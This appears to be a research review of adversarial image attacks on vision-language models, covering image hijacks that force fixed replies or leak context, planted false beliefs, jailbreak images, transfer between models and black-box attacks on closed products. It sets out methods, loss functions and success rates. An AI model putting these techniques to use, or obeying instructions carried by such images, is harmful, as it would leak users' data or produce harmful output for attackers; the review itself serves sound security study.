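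The main experiments on these three behaviours started from a photograph of the Eiffel Tower. To check whether the results depended on that picture, the researchers repeated the leak attack at 32/255 with five random photographs and a different template for each. The average success rate was 90%, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts. Each was a single instruction, and the leak attack only had to make the model copy short messages of this kind. The experiments therefore don't show how well the images would work late in a long conversation, or how reliably the model would copy several pages of private text.

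### Attacks confined to a patch

Bailey and colleagues tested their square patches, which stand in for one picture on a web page. Some patches had a fixed position, while others appeared at a random position each time, in both training and testing.

| Patch | Share of the image | Fixed string | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position, 100 pixels wide | 20% | 100% | 92% |
| Fixed position, 80 pixels wide | 13% | 100% | 79% |
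| Fixed position, 60 pixels wide | 7% | 95% | 4% |
| Fixed position, 40 pixels wide | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random position, 200 pixels wide | 80% | 99% | 36% |
| Random position, 160 pixels wide | 51% | 98% | 0% |
| Random position, 120 pixels wide | 29% | 0% | 0% |

A patch covering 7% of the image could make the model output a sentence the attacker chose, provided the attacker knew where the patch would appear. If the attacker didn't know, the patch had to cover about half the image. The leak attack always needed a larger patch, presumably because the model had to write the template correctly and also copy text that differed each time.

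Unlike the others, the patches trained for random positions contained recognisable objects, such as a downward arrow, and legible words from the target sentence. Bailey and colleagues suspect that a moving patch can't exploit how the model processes one particular spot, so it has to use features that the model interprets the same way in any position. Such a patch works partly like a written message, and a person looking at the screen could notice it.

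On a real web page, the attacker's patch would also have to work after the software shrinks the screenshot to CLIP's input size.

### Prompt Matching and the Eiffel Tower

The fourth behaviour was to act as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. When a statement that the tower was in Rome came before the question, the model gave answers consistent with that location to all 20 test questions.

Prompt Matching trains an image to have the same effect as the statement. With p for the statement and I for an ordinary image, the target behaviour is

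B_p(c) = M(I, p + c),

where p + c is the statement followed by the user's prompt. The image has to reproduce the full set of probabilities from the prompt alone, so the loss at each position in the reply is

− Σ (over all tokens v) P(v | I, p + c) · log P(v | x̂, c).

Suppose the statement raises the probability that an answer about holidays begins with "Rome" from 0.1% to 1%. The most likely first word stays the same, so a written example answer would be identical with or without the statement. The loss still falls as the image brings the probability of "Rome" closer to 1%.

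The researchers added 30,000 requests to the Alpaca instructions, using ten different wordings to ask the model to repeat the previous sentence. These requests probably provided a much stronger signal for training the image, because the previous sentence was the statement.

With no limit on the image, the model answered 17 of the 20 test questions as though the tower were in Rome. Asked which river runs beside the tower, for example, it named the Tiber. So, at least for some questions, the image had changed how the model reasoned about the tower rather than just making it repeat the statement.

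The success rate fell quickly as the limit on changes to the image tightened. It was 70% at 64/255, which lets each colour value move by a quarter of its full range, and 40% at 32/255. At 8/255, one of the model's 20 answers fitted Rome. The samples are very small, so 17 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 64% to 95%, and one success out of 20 with a rate from about 1% to 24%.

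The image was supposed to change the answers to all 20 questions, so the test couldn't show whether it also changed the model's answers to other questions. This would matter to an attacker spreading a false claim, because users would soon notice something was wrong if every reply mentioned Rome.

### The claim of 80% success

According to the study's abstract, every attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with small changes to the image. This is true of the fixed-string attack. The leak attack exceeded 80% only when the limit on changes to the image was at least 16/255. The false-belief attack exceeded 80% only when the researchers removed that limit, so its changes were not small.

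No test condition produced success rates above 80% for all four attacks. The jailbreak fell short when changes to the image were unlimited, and the false-belief attack fell short when they were limited to 16/255 or 32/255 per pixel. The headline claim combines the best result for each attack. This fairly summarizes what an attacker who can choose the conditions could achieve, but it makes the false-belief attack sound far more practical than it was.

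The results at 8/255 for the fixed string and the leak matter most to someone worried about planted images, because each was measured on 1,000 prompts with an exact automatic check, and the image still looks like the original photograph.

### Toxic text from LLaMA-2-Chat

Qi and colleagues took a different approach. They used no user prompts in the optimisation and only made 66 hateful sentences more likely, by minimising

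− Σ (from i = 1 to 66) log p(y_i | x),

where y_i is the i-th sentence and x is the image. They then paired the finished image with other prompts to see whether it made the model more harmful in general. This follows the logic of prompt tuning.

Qi and colleagues' version of LLaVA-LLaMA-2 differed slightly from the released one. To preserve LLaMA-2-Chat's safety training, they kept the language model's weights frozen when they added the image input. Bailey and colleagues used the version in which LLaVA's developers had trained the language model further, which may have weakened its refusals. Without an image, Qi and colleagues' model is identical to LLaMA-2-Chat, so their results are more direct evidence about Meta's safety training.

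The test used 1,225 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, chosen because they tend to draw out toxic continuations. Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, rated each continuation on six attributes, such as threats and profanity. A continuation counted as toxic if any score exceeded 0.5.

| Image | LLaVA-LLaMA-2, frozen | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 9.2% | 34.8% |
| 16/255 | 30.3% | 53.6% |
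| 32/255 | 52.3% | 59.4% |
| 64/255 | 51.5% | 67.2% |
| No limit | 50.6% | 66.0% |

Before the attack, LLaVA-LLaMA-2 produced toxic text far less often than MiniGPT-4, which is consistent with its heavier safety training. The attack raised LLaVA-LLaMA-2's rate more than fivefold, but the rate stayed below MiniGPT-4's at every attack budget, so the safety training may still have had some effect.

The size of the increase depends on the scorer. With Detoxify, a separate toxicity classifier, the rate for LLaVA-LLaMA-2 rose from 6.4% to 39.7% at 32/255. Both scorers show an increase, and it is much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

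Producing a toxic continuation is also different from complying with a dangerous request. A model can insult people and still refuse to explain how to commit a crime. Qi and colleagues tested compliance by hand only on MiniGPT-4, with 40 harmful instructions and ten replies to each.

| Kind of instruction | Unaltered image | Image, 16/255 | Image, no limit | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
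| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The 66 training sentences were all insults or expressions of hostility, yet the images also increased compliance with requests about crime and disinformation. This suggests that a narrow set of examples can weaken a model's refusals quite broadly. On another 1,000 prompts, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 9.4% of MiniGPT-4's replies with an ordinary image and 20% to 25% with adversarial ones.

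However, MiniGPT-4 was an easy target because it already complied with about half of the requests in two categories before any attack. The last category was also tiny, as its percentages fit three instructions with ten replies each. Qi and colleagues call their evaluation only a proof of concept.

### Were images really better than text?

Both studies compared image and text attacks directly and concluded that images make the stronger attack. For the text attack, Bailey and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the leading method at the time, to find 32 tokens to add to the end of every message. They left the image input empty.

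The researchers chose 32 tokens to match what they took to be the length of an image in LLaVA, but this appears to be a mistake. According to the paper, a patch 60 pixels wide covers 7% of the image and one 160 pixels wide covers 51%, which implies an image of 224 × 224 pixels. LLaVA produces 256 visual tokens for an image of that size, whereas MiniGPT-4 uses 32.

The image attack therefore had eight times as many positions in the prompt as the text attack. More tokens might have helped the text attack a good deal. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, a different text attack solved nearly three times as many cases with ten times as many tokens. But a longer text is slower to optimise, so 256 tokens might not have closed the gap. The error doesn't affect the images' success rates, but it means they were compared only with a short text attack.

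Scoring made a larger difference in the fixed-string test. The text attack scored only 13.5%, but most of its replies contained the target sentence followed by a few incorrect tokens, so a user would still have seen the recommendation to visit the attacker's site. On average, turning a reply into the 58-character target took about 12 single-character edits. In the leak test, however, the text attack did fail, because the model rarely filled in the template correctly.

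Text jailbreaks succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 64% for an image without limits and 76% for one at 4/255. Images at 8/255 and 16/255 reached 92%, but with 100 requests, a ten-point lead is only just larger than chance would be expected to produce. Bailey and colleagues call the unlimited case the most relevant for jailbreaks, because a user who attacks the model has no need to disguise the image. Text was ahead in that case, but the same user could choose one of the better images, so the low figure is due more to the training target than to the use of images.

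Qi and colleagues made a better-matched comparison on MiniGPT-4, because the image and the text took up the same number of positions. The text attack used about 12 times as much computation but never reduced the loss as far as an image attack limited to changes of 16/255 per pixel.

Attacks with a higher loss sometimes did more harm. The optimised text made 54.8% of MiniGPT-4's continuations toxic, slightly more than the image limited to 16/255, and it was also more effective than that image on disinformation requests. On requests about violence and crime, the text halved the model's compliance, and the study doesn't explain why. The image without a limit was more effective than the text on all four kinds of instruction, and it made 66.0% of continuations toxic.

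Qi and colleagues warn that better search methods may narrow the gap between image and text attacks, and the text method they used predates Greedy Coordinate Gradient. In the two studies, images had a clear advantage over text when the attacker needed exact control over the output. The advantage was smaller for jailbreaks, so a user who only wants to get past refusals may do nearly as well with text.

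### Fixed replies on newer open models

Later white-box experiments confirm that images can also force a chosen reply from newer models, although the simplest attacks often fail when the question changes. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models at 16/255 with five harmless target sentences and, like Bailey and colleagues, required an exact match. One target was a polite refusal, so a successful image would stop the model from discussing the picture at all.

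They fitted each image to one question and then asked others. The table shows results for plain PGD and for their own method.

| Model | PGD, same question | PGD, unrelated question | New method, same question | New method, unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69.2% | 23.8% | 98.0% | 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 92.8% | 3.5% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.8% | 1.6% | 88.0% | 66.2% |
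| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 96.4% | 29.6% | 98.0% | 64.5% |

When an image failed on a new question, Wang and colleagues found that the model was paying less attention to the picture and more to the user's words. Their method adds a penalty to the loss for every target token. With A_img and A_txt for the average attention that the token gives to visual tokens and to text tokens, the penalty is roughly

max(0, 1.5 − A_img / A_txt)².

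This term disappears once the visual tokens receive at least 1.5 times as much attention as the text. When the target was the refusal, removing the term reduced success on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14.0% on InternVL-2.5.

PGD's low figures are consistent with the 99% that Bailey and colleagues achieved on LLaVA-LLaMA-2, because Bailey's images were trained on 52,000 different instructions, while the PGD baseline images were trained on a single question or a few rewordings of it. Wang and colleagues didn't test a baseline trained on a large set of prompts, so it is unclear whether their method works better than that approach. Their method needed only 300 steps, which suggests that an attacker no longer needs such a large training set to make an image that works on most questions.

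The Qwen2.5-VL results again show how a weak attack can make a model look secure. PGD succeeded on only about a quarter of the questions it had been optimised for, but the new method succeeded on 88%.

An attack's reported success rate can depend more on how researchers define success than on the method. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) compared 6,615 pairs of replies from four open models, with one reply in each pair to a clean photograph and the other to an altered version. By a simple measure of text similarity, the attack disturbed 66.4% of the replies. Content related to the attacker's target appeared in 0.756% of them, and the target phrase itself appeared in two.

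These attacks were less direct than the others. Liu and Lao first optimised a synthetic image against open models, then used a separate network to convert it into faint noise for ordinary photographs. They acknowledge that this second step erases part of the target, so the low rate is a poor estimate of what a direct white-box attack can do. But the results show that an attack can change nearly every answer from some models without delivering the attacker's message. The exact-match tests on LLaVA-LLaMA-2 don't count such disturbed replies as successes.

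### Jailbreaks on newer open models

An image trained only to make the model open with an affirmative phrase can still fail to get a useful answer, as happened with LLaVA-LLaMA-2. In one set of experiments in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) trained an image to make the model begin every reply with the same phrase. In another, they remedied the problem by drawing the target at random from a list of affirmative replies.

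| Model | No attack | One fixed phrase | Varied replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9% | 20.5% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.9% | 48.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 3.4% | 48.3% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5% | 43.2% | 87.3% |

The figures are the share of replies to harmful questions that an automatic judge classified as unsafe. Varying the target raised the rate on all four models, including Llama 3.2 Vision, which keeps images out of the text sequence. On Phi-3.5-Vision, placing the fixed phrase at the start of the model's reply as text, with no image, worked better than using an image that targeted the phrase. It also worked slightly better on LLaVA-1.5.

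The images in these experiments could differ greatly from an ordinary photograph, but that doesn't hinder a user attacking their own model. The scores are less certain, because the judge saw only the reply and not the question. Rahmatullaev and colleagues compared this judge with the benchmark's own procedure on a separate attack. The judge gave 16.1% for Phi-3.5-Vision and 28.9% for LLaVA-1.5, while the benchmark's procedure gave 3.8% and 38.4%. Errors of that size could change the models' ranking, but they couldn't produce a rise from 2% to 93%.

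The method of Qi and colleagues has held up less well over time. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it with full access to Qwen2-VL-7B, alongside two later attacks, UMK and UltraBreak. UMK optimises an image and a piece of text together. UltraBreak, their own method, aims for replies with the right meaning instead of exact words.

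| Set of harmful requests | No attack | Method of Qi and colleagues | UMK | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 18.4% | 1.0% | 97.8% | 81.6% |
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 0.4% | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 26.2% | 5.4% | 54.8% | 57.3% |

On two of the three sets, the older method made the model comply less often than with no attack. This may be because the method trains the image to make the model produce hateful sentences, while these tests measured whether the reply fulfilled the request. A hateful reply that ignores the request would count as a failure here but as a success on RealToxicityPrompts.

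UltraBreak also adds an instruction to the user's text, telling the model how to begin its reply. Without the image, this text succeeded 15.9% of the time on SafeBench and 10.2% on AdvBench, so most of the effect comes from the image. Cui and colleagues also scored the AdvBench replies with StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and convincing a harmful answer is from 0 to 1. UltraBreak's replies averaged 0.45. If the failed attempts scored close to zero, the successful ones averaged about 0.6, so many of them were only partly useful to someone intending harm.

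## Does an image optimised on one model work on another?

Images optimised on public encoders can often make closed products, such as GPT-6 and Claude, describe a different picture from the one shown. Getting past a model's refusals is much harder. In a test of more than 40 open models, images optimised to do this almost never worked on models they weren't optimised on.

Researchers call success on a different model transfer, and they call the models an attacker optimises on surrogates.

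Many papers report an "attack success rate", but the term covers two different kinds of attack. One makes the model describe an image falsely. For this, the attacker has to make the other model's encoder respond to a photograph of a dog roughly as it would to a photograph of a harbour, and the language model then describes a harbour as it normally would. The other kind forces a chosen sentence or gets past a refusal, so the attacker has to make the language model do something that no ordinary picture would make it do. A 90% success rate for false descriptions is therefore poor evidence that jailbreaks transfer.

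### Early tests of hijacks and jailbreaks

Bailey and colleagues optimised image hijacks against two vision-language models at once, hoping that images that worked on both would also work on other models, but the transfer rate was 0%.

Qi and colleagues had partial success transferring images that elicit toxic text between MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and their own variant of LLaVA-LLaMA-2. An image optimised on one of these models also made the other two write toxic text more often.

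These results are compatible, because requiring the model to produce an exact sentence is a much stricter test than looking for a rise in toxicity. Qi and colleagues' test prompts already invited toxic text, so an image could raise the rate without giving the attacker real control over the reply.

### More than 40 models and almost no transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, including Bailey, ran the largest of these tests in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). They mainly used Prismatic, a collection of open models built with the same code but different encoders, language models and training data. It includes a reproduction of LLaVA-1.5. The team added 18 models of its own with newer language models. The language models it used included LLaMA-2-Chat.

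The researchers optimised each image for up to 50,000 steps to make harmful and useful replies more likely. They stated no limit on how much the pixels could change, so a tight limit can't explain the failures to transfer between models. Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, rated each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and helpful to the user), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. They compared each optimised image with its unoptimised starting image to remove the effect that any picture can have on a model's refusals.

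They first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded on its own model in fewer than 500 steps, and safety training in the language model made no clear difference to how long it took. None of the images worked on any other model, even one that shared the attacked model's encoder or language model. This held for three sets of training text and for images that started from noise or from a photograph.

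Attackers often improve transfer between image classifiers by optimising an image against several models together. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three groups of eight vision-language models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, including on requests not used to optimise it, but failed on every model outside the group.

Attacking eight models also took about as many steps as attacking one. The researchers suggest that there are so many possible images that an optimiser can find one that works on all eight models without relying on anything the models have in common. A text attack of 20 tokens has at most about 10^100 possible versions, while their 512 × 512 images have nearly 10^2,000,000.

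Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't claim transferable attacks are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods, and they think a different way of optimising the images might have changed the result.

### Transfer between near-identical models

The researchers then tested transfer where it should be easier, between four models with the same CLIP encoder, the same version of Vicuna and the same random starting weights in the connector. One was trained on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data and the other three on that data plus extra examples. An image optimised on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 0.15 to between 0.4 and 0.6. With the same image, the first model scored about 0.875.

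Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image optimised on a model after one pass through its training data still had some effect after another quarter or half pass. After three passes, the jailbreak had lost most of its effect, with a score of about 0.4 compared with about 0.3 without an attack.

LLaVA is trained in two stages, the first of which trains only the connector. The Prismatic developers had found that a single joint stage works just as well. In the most informative comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues tested two models that started from identical weights, one trained in a single stage and the other in two. Images optimised on the one-stage model had no effect on the two-stage model.

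The first stage changes the two-stage model's connector, so the second stage starts from different weights. The researchers infer that how the connector passes visual information to the language model is critical to transfer. If they are right, two teams could build models from the same copies of CLIP and LLaMA-2-Chat, and a jailbreak image optimised on one model could still fail on the other because each team trained its own connector.

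Images transferred better when they were optimised on many closely related models at once. The team optimised images on eight of nine such models and tested them on the ninth. The images worked nearly as well on the ninth model as on the other eight, except when the ninth was the two-stage model, on which they still failed. An attacker can rarely use this method against a closed product, because they would need several near-copies of it.

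### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Text jailbreaks have transferred between language models, and adversarial images have transferred between image classifiers for years, so the failure of image jailbreaks to transfer between vision-language models needs explaining. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that attacks on the input can transfer because every model receives the same input, while attacks on a model's representation, the numbers it computes internally, normally can't because each model arranges those numbers differently.

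They prove this for a simple case. Let a network compute

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is its representation of the input x and the weights w turn that representation into an output. A second network uses a rotated representation, Q⁻¹φ(x), and the matching weights Qᵀw. The rotation cancels out, so the two networks give the same output for every input, and any attack on x works equally well on both.

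If the attacker adds δ directly to the representation, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. When δ is the most effective change of its size for the first network and Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the ratio of the second effect to the first averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√H. A LLaVA-LLaMA-2 visual token has 5,120 numbers, so the second network's output would typically change by about 1.4% as much as the first's, and half of the time it would change in the wrong direction.

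Gupta and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way by training ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Pixel changes made to fool one classifier fooled the others almost as often, while changes to internal layers mostly failed to transfer.

In a test on language models, researchers optimised 80 vectors and placed them before the user's words. The vectors jailbroke the model they were made for, though not reliably, and were mostly useless on independently developed models. They did transfer among 13 versions of one small Llama 3 model that differed in the amount and kind of further training. The average cosine similarity between the internal vectors of these versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

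### How well does this explain the failures?

The theory seems to predict that image jailbreaks should transfer, because an image is an input. Gupta and colleagues reply that text is the real input of a vision-language model, and that an image acts more like a change to its internal vectors. This is reasonable for LLaVA, which places visual tokens among the word vectors. But they reinterpreted images this way after the failures to transfer were known, so the claim needs separate evidence.

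Two findings suggest, as the two-stage experiment did, that the connector is what stops image attacks from transferring. First, the researchers passed ordinary test images through several models and compared the vectors that came out of the connectors. No two models produced similar vectors there, but by the last layer, models with the same language model did. Second, the researchers skipped the encoder and connector and optimised the visual tokens directly, and these attacks did transfer. An attacker can't do this to a product that accepts only pictures, because the product's own connector will process whatever they upload.

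Their test of text attacks on vision-language models is less helpful because the models received no image, so it mostly repeats what researchers already knew about language models. Text optimised on two Prismatic models jailbroke the other 14 at rates from 0% to 100%, and it worked better when the language model was the same.

The connector can't be the whole explanation either. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Rando and colleagues failed to transfer image jailbreaks between Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start and have no LLaVA-style connector. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the Chameleon models' internal representations of images also differ too much for jailbreaks to transfer, but they did not test this.

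The proof also covers only networks that agree on every possible input. Two vision-language models may agree on photographs of dogs and still respond differently to an image that looks like coloured static. Transfer probably depends on whether both models respond alike to the feature that the attack exploits. If so, a jailbreak image fails to transfer because it relies on quirks of one model, while an image that many encoders represent much like a harbour is much more likely to transfer.

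### Two reports that jailbreaks do transfer

In 2024, Niu and colleagues reported that images optimised on three versions of MiniGPT-4 also jailbroke LLaVA and other open models. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this. Niu and colleagues counted any reply that did not begin with a stock refusal as a success, even if it was nonsense, and they did not report how often the models complied without an attack. Their success rate for LLaVA, about 25%, is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues found for their own models without an attack. Niu and colleagues' showcase example is a fake news story that LLaVA wrote when given an optimised image. Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA the same request without any image and got almost the same story.

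Rahmatullaev and colleagues made a similar claim in 2025. They optimised an image on three of four models and tested it on the fourth, repeating this with each model left out in turn. The table shows the share of replies that an automatic judge rated unsafe.

| Model left out of the optimisation | No attack | Image trained on one fixed phrase | Image trained on varied replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
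| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 3.4% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5% | 31.4% | 32.2% |

The image had almost no effect on three of the four models, which is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' findings. The claim of transfer depends on the fourth, LLaVA-1.5, where unsafe replies rose by about 13 percentage points.

Even that rise may not come from the optimisation. In the "no attack" condition, the model received the question without an image. Liu, Shang and colleagues found that adding even a blank image can sharply raise LLaVA-1.5's rate of unsafe replies. To show transfer, Rahmatullaev and colleagues would have had to compare their image with an ordinary photograph or random noise.

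Another of their results gives a rough idea of what such a comparison might show. The SafeBench benchmark includes pairs of text and pictures designed to test safety training but not optimised on these models. These pairs drew unsafe replies almost as often as the transferred image did on LLaVA-1.5, and far more often on the other three models.

The apparent conflict between this study and the one by Schaeffer and colleagues is therefore mostly over whether a modest rise in unsafe replies, compared with no image, should count as transfer. The studies also tested different models, but both included a form of LLaVA-1.5.

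### False descriptions from closed products

Attacks that make a model describe an image falsely have transferred much better. In 2023, Yunqing Zhao and colleagues introduced AttackVLM, which uses only an image encoder. It alters a photograph so that, to the encoder, it resembles another picture the attacker chooses. The altered images transferred to open models, including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4.

M-Attack, which Zhaoyi Li and colleagues published in March 2025, compares parts of the two pictures instead of the whole images and uses several encoders together. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model.

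Members of the same group have since improved M-Attack. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that its search was erratic. When they slightly shifted the part of the picture being compared, the gradient pointed in an almost unrelated direction. Their new version, M-Attack-V2, averages over several views to find changes that help in all of them.

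The test used 100 pairs of pictures and a budget of 16/255. A judge model compared the product's description of the altered photograph with a description of the attacker's chosen picture, and a similarity of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 counted as success. This threshold is lenient, so the table also shows how often the product's description contained all the keywords people had assigned to the chosen picture.

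| Product | AttackVLM, best result | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, all keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3% | 40% | 61% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 24% | 76% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 85% | 97% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 5% | 95% | 98% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2% | 88% | 95% | 35% |

The 2023 method, which uses one encoder at a time, barely works on these products. M-Attack-V2 works on all of them, but usually conveys only part of the chosen picture. For example, a description might mention a boat but omit the harbour.

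The exact percentages are less certain than they look in the table. In another test with what appear to be the same settings, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on GPT-6 Luna 58% of the time instead of 76%. A larger test with 1,000 pairs, which is more reliable, gave 53% for GPT-6 Astra, 52% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 61% for GPT-6 Luna, 88% for Gemini and 97% for Grok.

Success depends heavily on the perturbation budget. On the three GPT-6 models, it was between 44% and 51% at 8/255 and no more than 20% at 4/255. On Grok, it was higher, at 98% for 8/255 and 57% for 4/255. People who knew that some pictures had been altered picked out 42% of the altered ones at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255. People with no reason to be suspicious would presumably notice fewer.

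Reasoning about the image gave little protection. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98% of the time on o3, an OpenAI model that can reason about images before it answers. In some cases, o3 mentioned suspicious marks in the image but still described the attacker's picture.

### Finding the parts of a picture that matter

Two other studies from 2026 try to find the parts of a picture that matter to most models, to avoid wasting the budget on areas that have little effect on a product.

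In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026), Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy covered parts of each photograph, recorded how an open model's description changed, and concentrated the attack on the parts with the greatest effect. With a budget of 16/255, the same 0.3 threshold and no queries to the product, their images succeeded in 93% of attempts on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three keywords appeared in only 10% to 19% of descriptions. When they studied the product's replies instead of the open model's, using 121 queries per image, the success rates rose to 97%, 85% and 70%.

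The attack also worked on LLaVA-1.5 in 81% of cases, but this is not a pure test of transfer because one of the eight surrogate encoders was the 336-pixel version of CLIP that LLaVA-1.5 uses.

Zhang and colleagues set an easier goal, which was to make the description wrong without making it match a chosen picture. They point out that a change made using one encoder must also affect the product's encoder, and that this effect must then reach the text. To choose where to alter the picture, they used a caption to find the areas most relevant to what it described. These areas had an overlap of 0.223 with the ones LLaVA-1.5 relied on, about twice the overlap for CLIP's own attention map.

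An automatic judge counted the descriptions produced under the attack as wrong in 80% of cases on GPT-4o, 67% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 82% on GPT-5.4. The paper gives the limit on pixel changes as 8/255, but by its formula this is an average over the picture. If relevance were spread evenly over a quarter of the picture and were zero elsewhere, pixels in that quarter could change by about 27/255. A comparison with attacks that keep every pixel within 8/255 would then unfairly favour the new method.

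Images optimised on LLaVA's type of encoder worked better on LLaVA than on models with different encoders, but by less than one might expect. When Zhang and colleagues optimised images on CLIP ViT-L/14 alone, they succeeded on LLaVA in 55% of cases, compared with 39% on Qwen2.5-VL and 41% on InternVL3.

### What a public encoder reveals about a closed product

Attackers can learn a good deal from public encoders about which small changes make one picture resemble another to a closed product. M-Attack-V2 used only CLIP-type encoders for the results in the table, and it affected products from four companies. This doesn't show that those products contain CLIP. Networks trained separately on large collections of pictures seem to learn features similar enough for some changes to work on many of them. Adding two open models of other kinds to the surrogates raised success on GPT-6 Astra from 60%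 to 73%, so no single encoder captures everything the product responds to.

The attacker learns much less about how the product turns those features into words. An attacker who wants a false description hardly needs to know this, because the product is trained to describe whatever the encoder's features represent. The knowledge is important for a jailbreak or for forcing a fixed sentence, since the image then has to produce a particular effect in a language model the attacker can't inspect.

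The difference in goals probably matters more than the freedom to change pixels that Schaeffer and colleagues blame. Even if each colour value can change by at most 16 out of 255, a 224 × 224 photograph has up to about 10^228,600 altered versions, yet false descriptions transfer because the attacker aims for something that many encoders recognise. Shayegani and colleagues combined the two goals on the original LLaVA by using pictures of written instructions as targets, with mixed results. The tests of M-Attack-V2 and the October study used ordinary pictures as targets, so they don't show whether pictures of instructions would work on current products.

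Results on one version of a product are also a poor guide to the next. M-Attack succeeded on GPT-5 98% of the time in tests by Zhao and colleagues and 96% of the time in tests by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy. On Claude, the first team reported 85% success against Sonnet 5.5, while the second reported 9% against Sonnet 4.6. The teams used different surrogates and pictures, but their similar results on GPT-5 suggest that much of this gap comes from the Claude models. If so, the newer Claude model was far easier to fool. OpenAI's newer model was harder to fool, as M-Attack's success rate fell from 98% on GPT-5 to 40% on GPT-6 Astra.

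A failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a product is secure. When Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image directly against an open model, the attack always succeeded within a few hundred steps, even on models that had resisted every image optimised on other models. A closed product may be just as vulnerable to someone who has its weights.

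## Who is at risk when an open model can be attacked through images?

People are most at risk when they let an assistant based on a known open model read strangers' pictures and act on its own output. In tests from 2025 and 2026, researchers used a single altered image to make such assistants choose the wrong product or run commands on a computer. Someone who jailbreaks a model on their own machine gains much less from an image attack, because they have easier ways around the model's refusals. Criminals have already planted instructions for AI systems in emails and files, but the known cases used text.

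### A user who runs the model privately

Bailey and colleagues define the ideal jailbreak as an image that removes the effect of safety training altogether. For a harmful request c, the behaviour they want is

B_jail(c) = M_base(c),

where M_base is the version of the model before safety training. They used affirmative opening sentences as a stand-in because, as Bailey and colleagues note, an attacker may not have that version. In the case of LLaMA-2, anyone can download it.

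The base LLaMA-2 model makes a poor assistant until someone fine-tunes it on questions and answers, but this is inexpensive, and LMSYS did it to make Vicuna v1.5. The user can also fine-tune LLaMA-2-Chat until it stops refusing harmful requests. LLaVA's developers may have accidentally weakened its refusals by fine-tuning it on examples unrelated to harmful requests, so someone who chooses examples to remove the refusals should need fewer examples.

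Someone who runs the model can use an even simpler method, writing the first words of its reply and letting it continue. In tests by Rahmatullaev and colleagues, this worked better on two models than an image trained to make the model produce the same words.

An image jailbreak adds little to what someone with a private copy of the model can already do. It also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, and a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023 contains much less knowledge than current open models.

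The argument is weaker for hosted services. A company may run an open model on its own servers and let customers upload pictures, but not let them change the weights or write the start of a reply. A customer who knows which model it is can download the same weights, use them to optimise an image, and upload it. The company's chatbot then produces forbidden text under the company's name. Filtering the customer's words may not help, since Shayegani and colleagues got past refusals by moving the forbidden subject into the picture and asking an innocent question about it.

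Images are also easier to share than models. One skilled person can make an attack image, and people with no technical knowledge can upload it to the same service from a phone. A fine-tuned copy of LLaVA-LLaMA-2, by contrast, is a large download that needs a powerful machine to run.

### Open models used as filters

If a website uses a vision-language model to decide which uploads to allow, the attacker is the person who uploads a forbidden picture, and the victims are the site and its visitors. Carlini and colleagues mention evading content filters as a reason to study adversarial examples.

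An image filter built on an open model has to process pictures from strangers, and the software acts on every answer the model gives. The prompt is probably the same each time, so an attacker needs an image that works for only that prompt. The attacker may also be able to try again after a rejection. A wrong description can be enough to get a picture accepted, and attacks that use only the public image encoder are good at causing wrong descriptions.

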